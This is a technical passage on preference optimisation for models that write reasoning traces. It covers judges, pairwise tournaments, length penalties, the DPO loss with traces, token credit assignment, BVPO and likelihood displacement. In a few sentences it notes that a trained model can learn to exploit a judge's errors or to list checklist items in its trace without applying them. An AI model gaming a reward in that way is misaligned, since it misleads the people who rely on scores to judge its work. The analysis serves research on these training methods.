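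When Huang and colleagues told Llama-3-8B-Instruct to reason before judging, without training it to do so, its RewardBench accuracy fell from 68.8% to 58.8%, an initial loss like the one in chat. After training on HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset, the reasoning judge reached 84.1%, but an ordinary reward model built from the same language model and data reached 83.9%. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the reasoning judge led by much more, 85.3% to 77.3%. These figures are from the better of two training methods, DPO with the critic or online reinforcement learning with a reward for correct verdicts.

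Long evaluations create another difficulty, because only a few tokens at the end determine the verdict. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*, worried that the rest of the text would dilute the training signal. They used three kinds of preference pair:

- In 70% of the pairs, both outputs contain a written critique and a verdict, and only the chosen output has the right verdict.
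- In 15%, the researchers removed the critiques, so the judge learns directly from the verdicts.
- In the remaining 15%, the judge receives a correct evaluation and has to reconstruct the responses it describes. The original responses are the chosen output, and a weaker model's attempt to reconstruct them is the rejected one.

*Direct Judgement Preference Optimization* trained judges with 8, 12 and 70 billion parameters on 680,000 pairs of this kind. The smallest judge averaged 80.9% across seven benchmarks of paired responses, compared with 76.8% for GPT-4o. The paper also reports that the verdict-only pairs improved performance even when the judge wrote critiques in testing.

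More recent judges are often trained with online reinforcement learning instead of DPO. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) lists two trained with GRPO, and cites an earlier analysis in which fine-tuned judges learned to classify the kinds of example in their training data rather than to evaluate responses in general. Most of the evidence for reasoning judges is benchmark accuracy, which doesn't guarantee that training a model with them will make it write better. Saha and colleagues left the use of EvalPlanner as a reward model to future work.

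### Turning comparisons into scores

A reward model produces a ranking directly, but a pairwise judge has to compare the candidates two at a time. Eight candidates make 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs. Wu and colleagues ran the judge on each pair twice, with the order of the responses swapped, making 56 calls per prompt. With 5,000 prompts, each round of training takes 280,000 comparisons by a 70-billion-parameter model, whereas the reward model ArmoRM needs only 40,000 scores.

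The second call is there because the order of the responses can change which one a judge picks. On held-out data from HelpSteer2, the Self-Taught Evaluator was right 71.0% of the time, averaged over both orders, but right in both orders for only 60.6% of pairs. So in about a fifth of pairs, the judge picked a different response when the order changed.

Let $B_{mn}$ be the number of times response m beat response n in the two calls: 0, 1 or 2. Ties and unreadable verdicts count for neither side. Wu and colleagues then fit a score $s^k$ for each response, in the manner of the Elo ratings used in chess, by choosing the scores that make the observed results most likely:

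$$\max_{s^1, \dots, s^8} \sum_{m,n} B_{mn} \log \sigma(s^m - s^n)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, but here it is fitted to the judge's verdicts and each response gets its own score. If the verdict changes when the two responses are shown in the opposite order, each response gets one win, which pulls their scores together. A response that wins every comparison has no finite best score, because raising its score always improves the fit, so the software has to stop at some point or penalise extreme scores.

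When the judge compares every pair of responses equally often, the fitted scores rank the responses in the same order as counting wins. Fitting scores is worth the extra work when a later step, such as the length adjustment below, uses the size of the gaps between scores as well as the order.

Tournaments can reduce the number of comparisons. Zhang and colleagues tested a seeded knockout, which takes 2N − 2 comparisons for N candidates. For eight candidates that is 14, whereas comparing every pair takes 28. The model writes one candidate without random sampling, and the judge compares each of the other seven with it. The resulting rough order sets the seeding, so that the strongest candidate meets the weakest in the first round. The knockout then takes another seven comparisons. As in TPO, the judge compares each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of calls.

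On the researchers' benchmark of travel-planning requests, models trained with the knockout had an average win rate of 32.5%, compared with 32.9% for models trained with all 28 comparisons. The knockout did better on two of the five types of task, so the overall difference is probably noise. A tournament that eliminated candidates after two losses, with random initial pairings and as many comparisons as the knockout, reached 30.2%. Using only the seven seeding comparisons gave 27.8%.

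The experiment used online reinforcement learning, which learns from the whole ranking, whereas TPO needs only the best and worst candidates. A knockout is good at finding the best candidate but less suited to finding the worst, because four of the eight go out in the first round and only their average match scores separate them. For DPO, a few more comparisons among the losers might make sense.

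### Showing the judge only the response

Wu and colleagues give two main reasons for hiding the traces from the judge. First, no available judge could evaluate traces, and building one would be hard because little human thinking has been recorded. Even if more were recorded, the thoughts that help a person might not help a language model. Second, users only see the response. Scoring the trace separately would add an objective that a model could improve on without writing more useful responses.

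Bhaskar and colleagues tested the alternative by giving the reward model the trace and the response together. Llama-3.1-8B's average across seven benchmarks fell from 42.1 to 36.4. Chat scores fell most, with Arena-Hard dropping from 15.9 to 9.2, while scores for general knowledge and instruction following rose slightly. The researchers conclude that the reward model isn't well calibrated for reasoning traces.

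That explanation is plausible, because Skywork-Reward was trained on finished responses. A useful trace may contain false starts, abandoned ideas and blunt criticism of a draft, which would look like faults in a response. Training against such a judge could push the model to write polished traces that contain less useful reasoning. The test covers one policy and one reward model, though, so it shows only that this judge was unsuitable for traces.

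Contrary to the usual practice, ArenaRL's judge evaluates the model's reasoning and tool use as well as its final answer, using written criteria for each. The resulting model had an average win rate of 41.8% on the travel benchmark, compared with 16.4% for a model trained by GRPO with individual scores. But the judge in the GRPO run was given only the answers, so ArenaRL's advantage could come from ranking the attempts, from judging the reasoning, or from both.

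How much a judge can check in a trace also depends on the task. A travel agent's trace includes searches and route calculations, so a judge can see whether the agent looked up the right train. A trace for a poem may contain nothing comparable.

Response-only judging has been common for verifiable tasks too. According to Bhaskar and colleagues, software stripped out DeepSeek-R1's traces before evaluation. This does little harm when responses are checked against an answer key. Hiding the trace from a judge model keeps out irrelevant text, but it also means a persuasive response can win even if its trace contains a mistake that the judge would have caught.

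### Length control

Some judges favour longer responses, and DPO will then train the model to write longer ones. When Wu and colleagues trained their direct-response baseline without correcting for length, its responses grew by about 15% in one round. They describe length control as essential, especially with the Self-Taught Evaluator, even though that judge's prompt includes an instruction not to let length influence the evaluation.

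Their correction lowers the scores of long responses before choosing the pair. If s is a response's score and l is its length, the adjusted score is

$$s \leftarrow N(s) - \rho\, N(l)$$

where N subtracts the average over the candidates for that prompt and divides by their standard deviation. This puts scores and lengths on the same scale. The constant ρ sets the strength of the penalty, and a value of zero turns it off.

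Suppose that a prompt has four candidates and ρ is 0.5:

| Candidate | Score | Words | N(s) | N(l) | Adjusted score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.70 | 200 | 0.69 | −0.57 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 400 | 1.24 | 1.71 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 180 | −0.69 | −0.80 | −0.29 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 220 | −1.24 | −0.34 | −1.07 |

The judge gave the second candidate the highest score, but that candidate is twice as long as the first and scored only slightly higher. After the adjustment, the first candidate becomes the chosen output, a change that occurs once ρ exceeds about 0.24. The fourth candidate is the rejected output with or without the adjustment.

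Wu and colleagues usually kept ρ between 0 and 0.5, using the smallest value at which the chosen outputs were, on average, no longer than the rejected ones. The example meets that condition, since the chosen response has 200 words and the rejected one has 220. Without the penalty, the chosen response would have had 400 words, and the model could have learned simply to write more.

The length penalty was effective, and neither TPO nor the baseline grew much more verbose in training. However, because N divides by the standard deviation, responses that differ by only a few words get the same spread of penalties as responses that differ by hundreds. The formula also penalises detail that the user asked for as much as padding. It applies only to the response, so it doesn't limit the length of the reasoning trace.

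### Choosing the best and the worst

In symbols, TPO's chosen output c and rejected output r are the candidates with the highest and lowest scores after any adjustment:

$$c = \arg\max_k s^k, \qquad r = \arg\min_k s^k$$

Each output keeps its own trace, and the thought prompt stays in both examples.

This rule uses only two of the eight outputs. Con-J's procedure, which pairs every correct judgement with every incorrect one, would get far more pairs from the same samples, but it relies on a clear line between right and wrong that open-ended responses lack. The judge may well be mistaken about which of two middling poems is better, and is less likely to be mistaken about the best and worst of eight.

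Choosing the highest-scoring response favours responses that the judge has overrated, since a top score can reflect quality, the judge's error, or both. A model trained on thousands of such choices can learn to exploit the judge's errors, which a later section covers. The procedure also produces a pair when all eight responses are about equally good and their order is close to random. Discarding prompts with a small gap between the best and worst scores would be one way to avoid this, but it would leave fewer examples.

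If each trace has only one response, a poor trace can end up preferred because its response happened to be good. EvalPlanner can avoid this by pairing evaluations that share a plan, because a program can check every verdict.

### How much the choice of judge matters

Bhaskar and colleagues repeated their main experiment with two other reward models. Skywork-V2 is a newer version of their usual judge, trained on more carefully curated data. They consider ArmoRM weaker than either version of Skywork. All the runs in the table start from the warm-started Llama-3.1-8B, and the model writes a trace in each.

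| Judge used in training | WildBench | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | Chat average | Creative Writing v3 | MMLU-Redux |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (warm start only) | −1.6 | 29.7 | 6.5 | 11.5 | 75.1 | 61.1 |
| ArmoRM | −5.9 | 43.3 | 6.9 | 14.8 | 63.3 | 54.6 |
| Skywork-Reward (default) | 38.1 | 52.3 | 15.9 | 35.4 | 80.9 | 61.7 |
| Skywork-V2 | 40.9 | 53.2 | 22.8 | 39.0 | 80.4 | 47.7 |

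The chat average was 39.0 with Skywork-V2 as the judge and 14.8 with ArmoRM, a gap of about 24 points. Traces added about 6 points with either judge, compared with direct-response baselines of 33.1 and 8.8 respectively. Finding a good judge therefore looks more important than adding a trace.

The stronger judge, Skywork-V2, did not improve every score. Bhaskar and colleagues write that a strong reward model can maintain performance outside chat, but with Skywork-V2 the MMLU-Redux score fell from 61.1 after the warm start to 47.7, a larger drop than with ArmoRM. Scores on factual recall and instruction following held up, so the loss was specific to MMLU-Redux.

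ArmoRM's poor showing is surprising because TPO used it to bring an 8-billion-parameter model to 52.5% on AlpacaEval and 37.3% on Arena-Hard. The choice of benchmarks partly explains the difference. In Bhaskar and colleagues' experiment, ArmoRM also improved the AlpacaEval score, by almost 14 points. Its chat average was low largely because the WildBench score fell, and TPO's evaluation didn't include WildBench. WildBench scores each response against a checklist written for the particular request, while AlpacaEval uses a judge's overall preference. ArmoRM may reward qualities that raise a response's overall rating without helping it meet specific requirements.

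The training also differed. TPO started from an instruction-tuned model and used DPO with a length penalty, whereas these runs started from a base model after the warm start and used GRPO, which kept sampling new outputs and reinforcing those that scored well. Such training can exploit a judge's weaknesses more heavily. None of the published runs changes these factors one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

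TPO's comparison of judges is another reason for caution about what counts as a strong judge. With synthetic prompts and the generic thought prompt, four rounds of training with ArmoRM led to win rates of 51.1% on AlpacaEval and 30.1% on Arena-Hard. The Self-Taught Evaluator, which has almost nine times as many parameters and writes an explanation for each verdict, led to 46.8% on AlpacaEval and 24.3% on Arena-Hard, down from 30.6% on Arena-Hard after two rounds. It also needed more length control, which suggests that its bias towards long responses was harder to remove.

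### Pairs made without a judge

Some methods avoid the computation and biases of a judge by deciding in advance which output will be better. *Self-Taught Evaluators* alters a request and uses the response to the altered version as the worse response to the original. TPO also forms a small number of pairs without the judge, because it rejects outputs that lack the marker between trace and response.

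Differences between models can serve the same purpose. To train a judge, *FairJudge* (2026) uses a stronger teacher's evaluation as the chosen output and the evaluation of the current judge, or a weaker one, as the rejected output, so nobody has to compare the two. The label will sometimes be wrong, because a weak model can do better than a strong one on a given example, but it should be right on average if the gap in ability is large enough.

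ThinkPO, a separate method from TPO, labels a long trace as preferred over a short one for the same question. Pairing therefore requires no judge or answer key, and the rule could help a model that stops reasoning too early on difficult problems. It is less suitable for open-ended tasks, where a long trace may be a careful plan or may just go over the same draft several times.

From pairs of this kind, the model learns a general preference, such as strong over weak or long over short, but not which of its own plans for a particular letter or poem produced the better result. Learning this requires comparing the responses, so TPO still depends on a judge for most of its pairs.

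## Applying direct preference optimisation to a trace and its response

DPO uses the preference pairs to change the model's weights. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived the loss in *Direct Preference Optimization* for models that respond directly, without a reasoning trace. The algebra barely changes when the output also contains a trace, but it becomes harder to tell which part of the output accounts for the preference.

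### From a reward to a loss on pairs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback looks for a policy π that earns high rewards without moving far from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses sampled from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π produces responses that the reference policy would rarely write. The constant β sets the size of the penalty. The penalty is useful because the reward model is accurate only on responses similar to its training data, and because the policy might otherwise keep repeating one high-scoring response.

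This problem has an exact solution. Let

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\exp(r(x,y')/\beta)\big]$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any one prompt, the objective then equals

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

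The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π\*. So the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r/β) and rescales. If β is 0.1 and one response scores 0.1 more than another, the odds in its favour rise by a factor of about 2.7.

Z(x) is an average over every possible response, so nobody can compute it exactly. Rafailov and colleagues get round this by solving the formula for the reward:

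$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel. Write $y^+$ for the chosen response, $y^-$ for the rejected one and $\pi_\theta$ for the model in training, and let

$$h_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

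be the log-ratio of a response, which measures how much more likely training has made it. The loss is the negative log of the probability that the formula gives to the recorded preference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\, h_\theta(y^+) - \beta\, h_\theta(y^-)\big)$$

Each scaled log-ratio, βh, acts as an implicit reward. Training uses the probabilities of two existing texts under two models, which take little compute to calculate. It does not require sampling new text while the weights are being updated.

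The gradient of the loss raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The gradient includes a weight, σ(−m), where m is the quantity inside the brackets. This weight is close to 1 when the model ranks the pair in the wrong order and close to 0 when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. When Rafailov and colleagues left the weight out, the model could degenerate.

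When a judge such as ArmoRM scores two responses, DPO uses only which one scored higher, so a gap of 0.01 counts as much as a gap of 0.3. The judge also prefers the same response every time, and the Bradley–Terry formula can match a preference that never varies only with an infinite gap in reward. The loss therefore keeps falling as the margin grows, and the KL penalty in the objective from which DPO is derived no longer sets a clear stopping point. In practice, learning slows because the weight on each pair shrinks as its margin grows, and researchers stop training early. Wu and colleagues trained for 10 epochs in each round of TPO and kept the checkpoint that did best on 1,500 validation prompts.

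If the preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry formula, the policy that minimises the loss can also depend on which responses the pairs contain. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO has a unique optimum for a given set of preference probabilities, reference policy and sampling method. Pairing the best response with the worst can therefore affect the result as well as reduce labelling errors.

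### Adding the trace

TPO treats the trace z and response y as a single output. The reward still depends only on the response, because the judge doesn't see the trace. Substituting (z, y) for y in the solution above gives

$$\pi^*(z, y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z, y \mid x)\, \exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}$$

Summing over all responses gives the new probability of a trace:

$$\pi^*(z \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, z)}\big[\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)\big]}{Z(x)}$$

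A trace becomes more likely if the responses that follow it tend to score well. But once the response is fixed, its reward is the same whichever trace came before it, so the exponential factor cancels:

$$\pi^*(z \mid x, y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x, y)$$

Suppose a model writes a plan half the time and a vague trace the other half, and then writes a good or a poor response. The good response scores about 0.11 more than the poor one, so with β = 0.1, its factor exp(r/β) is three times as large.

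| Probability | Reference policy | Optimal policy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Writing the plan | 50% | 59% |
| Good response after the plan | 80% | 92% |
| Good response after the vague trace | 40% | 67% |
| Good response overall | 60% | 82% |
| Plan, among outputs with a good response | 67% | 67% |

The optimal policy writes the plan more often, but most of the improvement in this example comes from better responses after either trace. The last row doesn't change because, among outputs that end in a good response, changing the proportions of plans and vague traces would add to the KL penalty without increasing the reward.

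The same applies to honesty, clarity and length. If a sensible trace and a rambling one lead to the same poem, the judge's score does not distinguish between them. Training can still change how traces read, for example if clear traces tend to produce better poems, or if learning from a limited number of pairs has side effects.

The exponential also favours traces that occasionally lead to an excellent response. Suppose β is 0.1 and responses always score 0.5 after a cautious plan, but score 0.3 or 0.7 equally often after a bold one. Both plans average 0.5, but the optimal policy multiplies the odds of choosing the bold plan over the cautious one by almost four. This makes sense because the optimal policy also learns to write the better response after the bold plan about 98% of the time.

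### The loss on one pair

The log-probability of an output is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the log-ratio separates into a part for the trace and a part for the response:

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(z, y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z, y \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(z \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x)} + \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x, z)}$$

Suppose that, partway through training, the log-ratios for one pair are as follows:

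| Output | Trace | Response | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chosen | +6 | +2 | +8 |
| Rejected | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Difference | 7 | 3 | 10 |

A log-ratio of +6 means that the model is now about 400 times as likely as the reference policy to write the chosen trace. For a trace of 150 tokens, that is an average increase of only about 4% in the probability of each token.

The margin is 8 − (−2) = 10. Bhaskar and colleagues used a β of 0.1 in their DPO runs, which gives a scaled margin of 1.0. The loss is −log σ(1.0) = 0.313, down from 0.693 at the start of training, when the policy and the reference are identical and every margin is zero. The gradient weight has fallen from 0.5 to σ(−1.0) = 0.269. With a β of 0.01, the same margin would give a loss of 0.644 and a weight of 0.475, so the model would move much further from the reference policy before the pair's gradient weight became small.

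Seven of the ten units of margin come from the traces. The loss would be the same if all ten came from the traces or all from the responses, because the formula uses only the total. A model can therefore lower the loss mostly by changing its traces, even though the judge's preference was based only on the responses.

The log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so the trace's share of the signal depends partly on its length. After one round of TPO, the trace made up 27% of the characters in an average output with the generic thought prompt and 53% with the specific one.

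### Which parts of the trace deserve credit

In the worked example, the update raises the log-probability of every token in the chosen output and lowers that of every token in the rejected output, all with the same weight, 0.1 × 0.269, or about 0.027. If the chosen trace for the poem in the style of Neruda contains a good idea for the opening image and a false statement about Neruda's life that the poem never uses, DPO reinforces both.

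Tokens' probabilities change by different amounts even though the tokens are weighted equally. When the model is already nearly certain of a token, such as the second half of a common word, its probability hardly changes. Where the two outputs begin with the same words, the increase from the preferred output and the decrease from the rejected one cancel exactly. A pair in which both outputs start with the phrase that introduces the thoughts therefore provides no training signal for that phrase.

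There is a reason to expect better credit assignment than this suggests. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, analyse DPO as a series of decisions about individual tokens. For a token $a_t$ in the trace, which earns no reward by itself, the optimal policy satisfies

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the text so far and V\* measures how good the prospects are from that point. If the idea for the opening image improves the prospects of a good poem, its tokens become more likely. An irrelevant remark doesn't change the prospects, so its probability should stay the same.

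An ideal policy would therefore assign credit correctly to each token. A single pair can't teach this, because the loss depends only on sums over all the tokens in each output. The model has to learn which tokens matter from many pairs, in which useful tokens appear more often in chosen outputs and irrelevant ones appear equally often in both. *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a study of DPO for writing database queries, cites evidence that models can do this to some extent.

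DPO is probably better at teaching a model general habits, such as listing the user's requirements or checking a draft, than at teaching it which idea suits a particular request. Those habits recur constantly across preference pairs, but TPO uses at most 5,000 new prompts in each round, and a good idea for one poem may never appear in another pair.

Researchers have since tried to assign credit more precisely, mostly in online reinforcement learning, where the usual methods also credit every token in an output equally. *Beyond Uniform Credit* (2026) argues that filler phrases and repetition dilute the learning signal. Its method gives more weight to tokens whose removal makes the correct answer less likely, which requires a known answer. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead assigns credit by calculating how the reward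 model's score would respond to a change at each token. This method outperformed GRPO in all four settings tested. It could help assign credit within an essay, but a reward model that reads only the response provides no gradients for the trace.

*Know When to Stop* (2026) lists other options, including Monte Carlo estimates of value. For an open-ended task, this could mean stopping partway through a trace, sampling several endings and having the judge score the resulting responses. This would show whether the next part of the trace improved the average score, but it would require many more samples.

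Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment*, take the more direct approach of scoring the trace. They give GPT-4o a pair of responses with a known preference and ask it to infer a checklist of considerations that made the preferred response better. During training, a second model scores how well each new trace covers the checklist. Since good traces often come with good responses, the researchers predict the checklist score from the response's reward and add a bonus only for the amount by which the actual score exceeds the prediction.

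They tested five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On average across three chat benchmarks, models trained with the bonus beat models trained without it 7.7 to 10.9 percentage points more often than they lost to them. By contrast, Bhaskar and colleagues saw a drop when they gave the trace to a reward model. With a checklist, the judge has specific things to look for, whereas an ordinary reward model treats the trace as if it were part of the response. But a model could learn to mention every consideration in its trace without applying it in the response, and the bonus would reward that.

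### One trace in place of all of them

The same response can follow many different traces. Users see only the response, so the ideal comparison is between the total probabilities of the two responses:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_z \pi_\theta(z, y \mid x)$$

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients*, call the DPO loss with these totals the marginal loss, $\mathcal{L}_m$. It is impossible to compute. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{1000}$ possible traces of 200 tokens. In practice, researchers use the one trace that the model happened to write before each response, which gives the trace-based loss:

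$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(z^+, y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z^+, y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(z^-, y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z^-, y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

This is the loss from the worked example, and the one that TPO uses.

Using the log-ratio of a trace and response together in place of the response's own log-ratio can introduce a large error. Suppose a response can follow either of two traces, and the reference policy gives the two complete outputs probabilities of 0.02 and 0.08. Training changes these to 0.04 and 0.07. The response's total probability rises from 0.10 to 0.11, a log-ratio of about +0.10. But the log-ratio is +0.69 with the first trace and −0.13 with the second, so the estimate depends heavily on which trace is in the data. The estimate is also wrong on average, since weighting the two values by the reference policy's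 probability of each trace given the response (0.2 and 0.8) gives +0.03.

However, the marginal and trace-based losses have compatible solutions. Summing the optimal policy for traces and responses over all traces gives the same π\*(y | x) as the original derivation, in which the output is a response alone. With unlimited data, a flexible enough model and preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry formula, training on single traces would produce the right distribution of responses. Reaching that distribution is difficult with a few thousand pairs and noisy updates.

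*Compute Aligned Training* (2026) handles the sum over traces differently. It notes that the probability of one trace and its answer can't exceed the total probability of the answer, so raising the first also raises a lower bound on the second. This works when the aim is only to make a correct answer more likely. It doesn't work for DPO, which subtracts one log-ratio from another, because the difference between two lower bounds isn't a bound on the difference between the quantities themselves.

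*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) trains a second model to propose traces from a hint about the answer, then uses those traces in a tighter lower bound. This again requires correct answers. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) treats the sum as part of a preference model and estimates its gradient without a bound, but it trains the reasoning of judges rather than of models that write the responses.

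### Bias-Variance Optimized Preference Optimization

Zhu and colleagues propose a simpler remedy, Bias-Variance Optimized Preference Optimization (BVPO). They start with models that already write long traces and sample two sets of responses to the same prompts. For the first set, the model writes a trace before responding, as usual. For the second, they put an empty pair of thinking tags in the prompt, so the model responds without writing a trace. A judge ranks the responses within each set, and the best and worst form a preference pair.

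The second set gives the empty-trace loss, $\mathcal{L}_e$, which is the DPO loss with an empty trace in both outputs. BVPO combines the two:

$$\mathcal{L}_c = \alpha \mathcal{L}_t + (1 - \alpha)\mathcal{L}_e$$

Their gradients combine in the same proportions, $g_c = \alpha g_t + (1-\alpha) g_e$. The trace-based gradient $g_t$ varies with the traces the model samples. The empty-trace gradient $g_e$ doesn't vary with them, but it leaves out the model's reasoning and may point in the wrong direction.

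If the prompt and responses are fixed and only the sampled traces vary, $g_e$ is a constant. Adding a constant doesn't affect variance, and multiplying a random quantity by α multiplies its variance by α², so

$$\text{Var}(g_c) = \alpha^2\,\text{Var}(g_t)$$

Setting α to 0.5 removes three-quarters of the variance from trace sampling, but halving the learning rate would reduce the variance of each update by the same factor. The method therefore helps only if $g_e$ provides useful direction in place of half of $g_t$.

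A second theorem addresses this by looking at the mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance, measured against μ, the gradient of the marginal loss. The weight that minimises the error is

$$\alpha = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(g_e - \mu)^\top (g_e - g_t)\big]}{\mathbb{E}\,\|g_e - g_t\|^2}$$

or the nearest value between 0 and 1. The theorem assumes that both gradients have finite means and variances and that they aren't always identical. With the optimal weight, the error of the mixture is never greater than the error of the better of the two gradients. This follows almost by definition, since weights of 0 and 1 are among the options.

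This weight can't be calculated during training because it depends on the marginal gradient μ, which is impossible to compute. Zhu and colleagues instead fix α at 0.5 in all their experiments, which the guarantee doesn't cover. For example, if the true gradient is the single number 1, $g_t$ averages 1 with a variance of 4, and $g_e$ is always 2, then their mean squared errors are 4 and 1. The best weight on $g_t$ is 0.2, which lowers the error to 0.8. A weight of 0.5 gives an error of 1.25, which is better than $g_t$ alone but worse than $g_e$ alone.

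The paper also proves a convergence bound for stochastic gradient descent in which bias and variance limit how close training can get to a solution. At one particular step size, the weight with the lowest mean squared error is also best for this bound. With smaller steps, variance matters less and the best weight shifts towards the traces. The experiments used AdamW, a different optimiser, so the bound motivates the method but doesn't directly describe these runs.

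There is good evidence that traces are noisy. For each prompt, the researchers sampled five outputs with thinking and five without. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the variance of the whole output's log-probability was about 10 times as high with thinking as without. The ratio was 3.7 for the 1.5-billion-parameter version and only 1.2 for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The paper doesn't report the variance of the gradients.

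All three models had learned to reason by supervised training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs and had no earlier preference training. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, and ArmoRM scored five responses to each prompt, excluding the traces. The baselines were DPO and SimPO, a similar method that uses no reference policy. The table compares BVPO with the better of the two. The figures are ordinary win rates, and "off" means the researchers disabled the trace in testing.

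| Model | Trace in testing | AlpacaEval 2, best baseline | AlpacaEval 2, BVPO | Arena-Hard, best baseline | Arena-Hard, BVPO |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | On | 18.3 | 26.1 | 19.1 | 24.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Off | 19.3 | 25.2 | 17.7 | 24.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | On | 6.4 | 8.6 | 5.5 | 8.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Off | 7.8 | 10.6 | 7.2 | 8.0 |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | On | 49.1 | 50.6 | 69.2 | 71.5 |
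| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Off | 41.2 | 46.6 | 62.1 | 66.8 |

The 7-billion-parameter model had the largest gains, 7.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 6.8 on Arena-Hard. Length control reduced the AlpacaEval gain to 5.1 points. With thinking on, the gains were much smaller for the 8-billion-parameter model. Its traces added the least noise, so this result fits the variance explanation.

The 6.8-point gain was measured with the trace off. An advantage in that mode is unsurprising, because BVPO trains the model to respond without a trace and the trace-based loss does not. On the 8-billion-parameter model, DPO and SimPO lowered the trace-off Arena-Hard score from 65.2 to about 62.

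More varied data could also explain part of BVPO's gains with the trace on. When α is 0.5, BVPO amounts to ordinary DPO on an equal mixture of pairs with and without traces, so it trains on two pairs per prompt. The published comparisons don't include other values of α, empty-trace pairs alone or a trace-based run with twice as many pairs. Any of these would help separate the effect of lower variance from that of extra data.

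Training on general chat prompts with BVPO raised the models' average scores on six mathematics benchmarks by 1.4 to 4.0 points compared with their scores before this training. DPO also produced most of the 4.0-point gain, and BVPO scored about one point higher than DPO for each model.

### When the chosen output also becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends on the difference between two log-ratios, so it can fall while both outputs become less likely. In the worked example, the chosen output had a log-ratio of +8 and the rejected one had −2. If the log-ratios were −5 and −15 instead, the difference would still be 10 and the loss would still be 0.313, but the model would be about 150 times less likely to write the chosen output than it was before training.

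*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this likelihood displacement. It is harmless if the probability moves to other responses that are just as good, such as paraphrases of the chosen one. But the probability can move to much worse responses, including some with the opposite meaning. The paper shows that this can happen even when a model trains on a single prompt with one-token responses.

*DPO-Shift* (2025) found that DPO lowered the average likelihood of both chosen and rejected responses on test data. One likely cause is that the same weights determine the probability of every response. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that a single update on one pair raised the probability of the chosen response and of responses with a similar meaning. When a dataset contains many pairs, an update meant to lower the probability of one pair's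 rejected response can therefore also lower that of another pair's chosen response. Two traces that one model writes for the same request are often alike, which makes this interference more likely.

The choice of reference policy matters too, as the token-level analysis by Rafailov and colleagues points out. For outputs sampled from the reference policy, the average log-ratio equals minus a KL divergence:

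$$\mathbb{E}_{(z,y) \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(z, y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z, y \mid x)}\right] = -\text{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big) \le 0$$

If the candidates come from the reference policy, any change to the policy makes their log-ratios negative on average. The log-ratios of the chosen outputs can still rise, but only if those of the other outputs fall by more than enough to offset the increase.

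In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang and colleagues prevent the decline by adding a second term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(z^+, y^+ \mid x)}{|z^+| + |y^+|}$$

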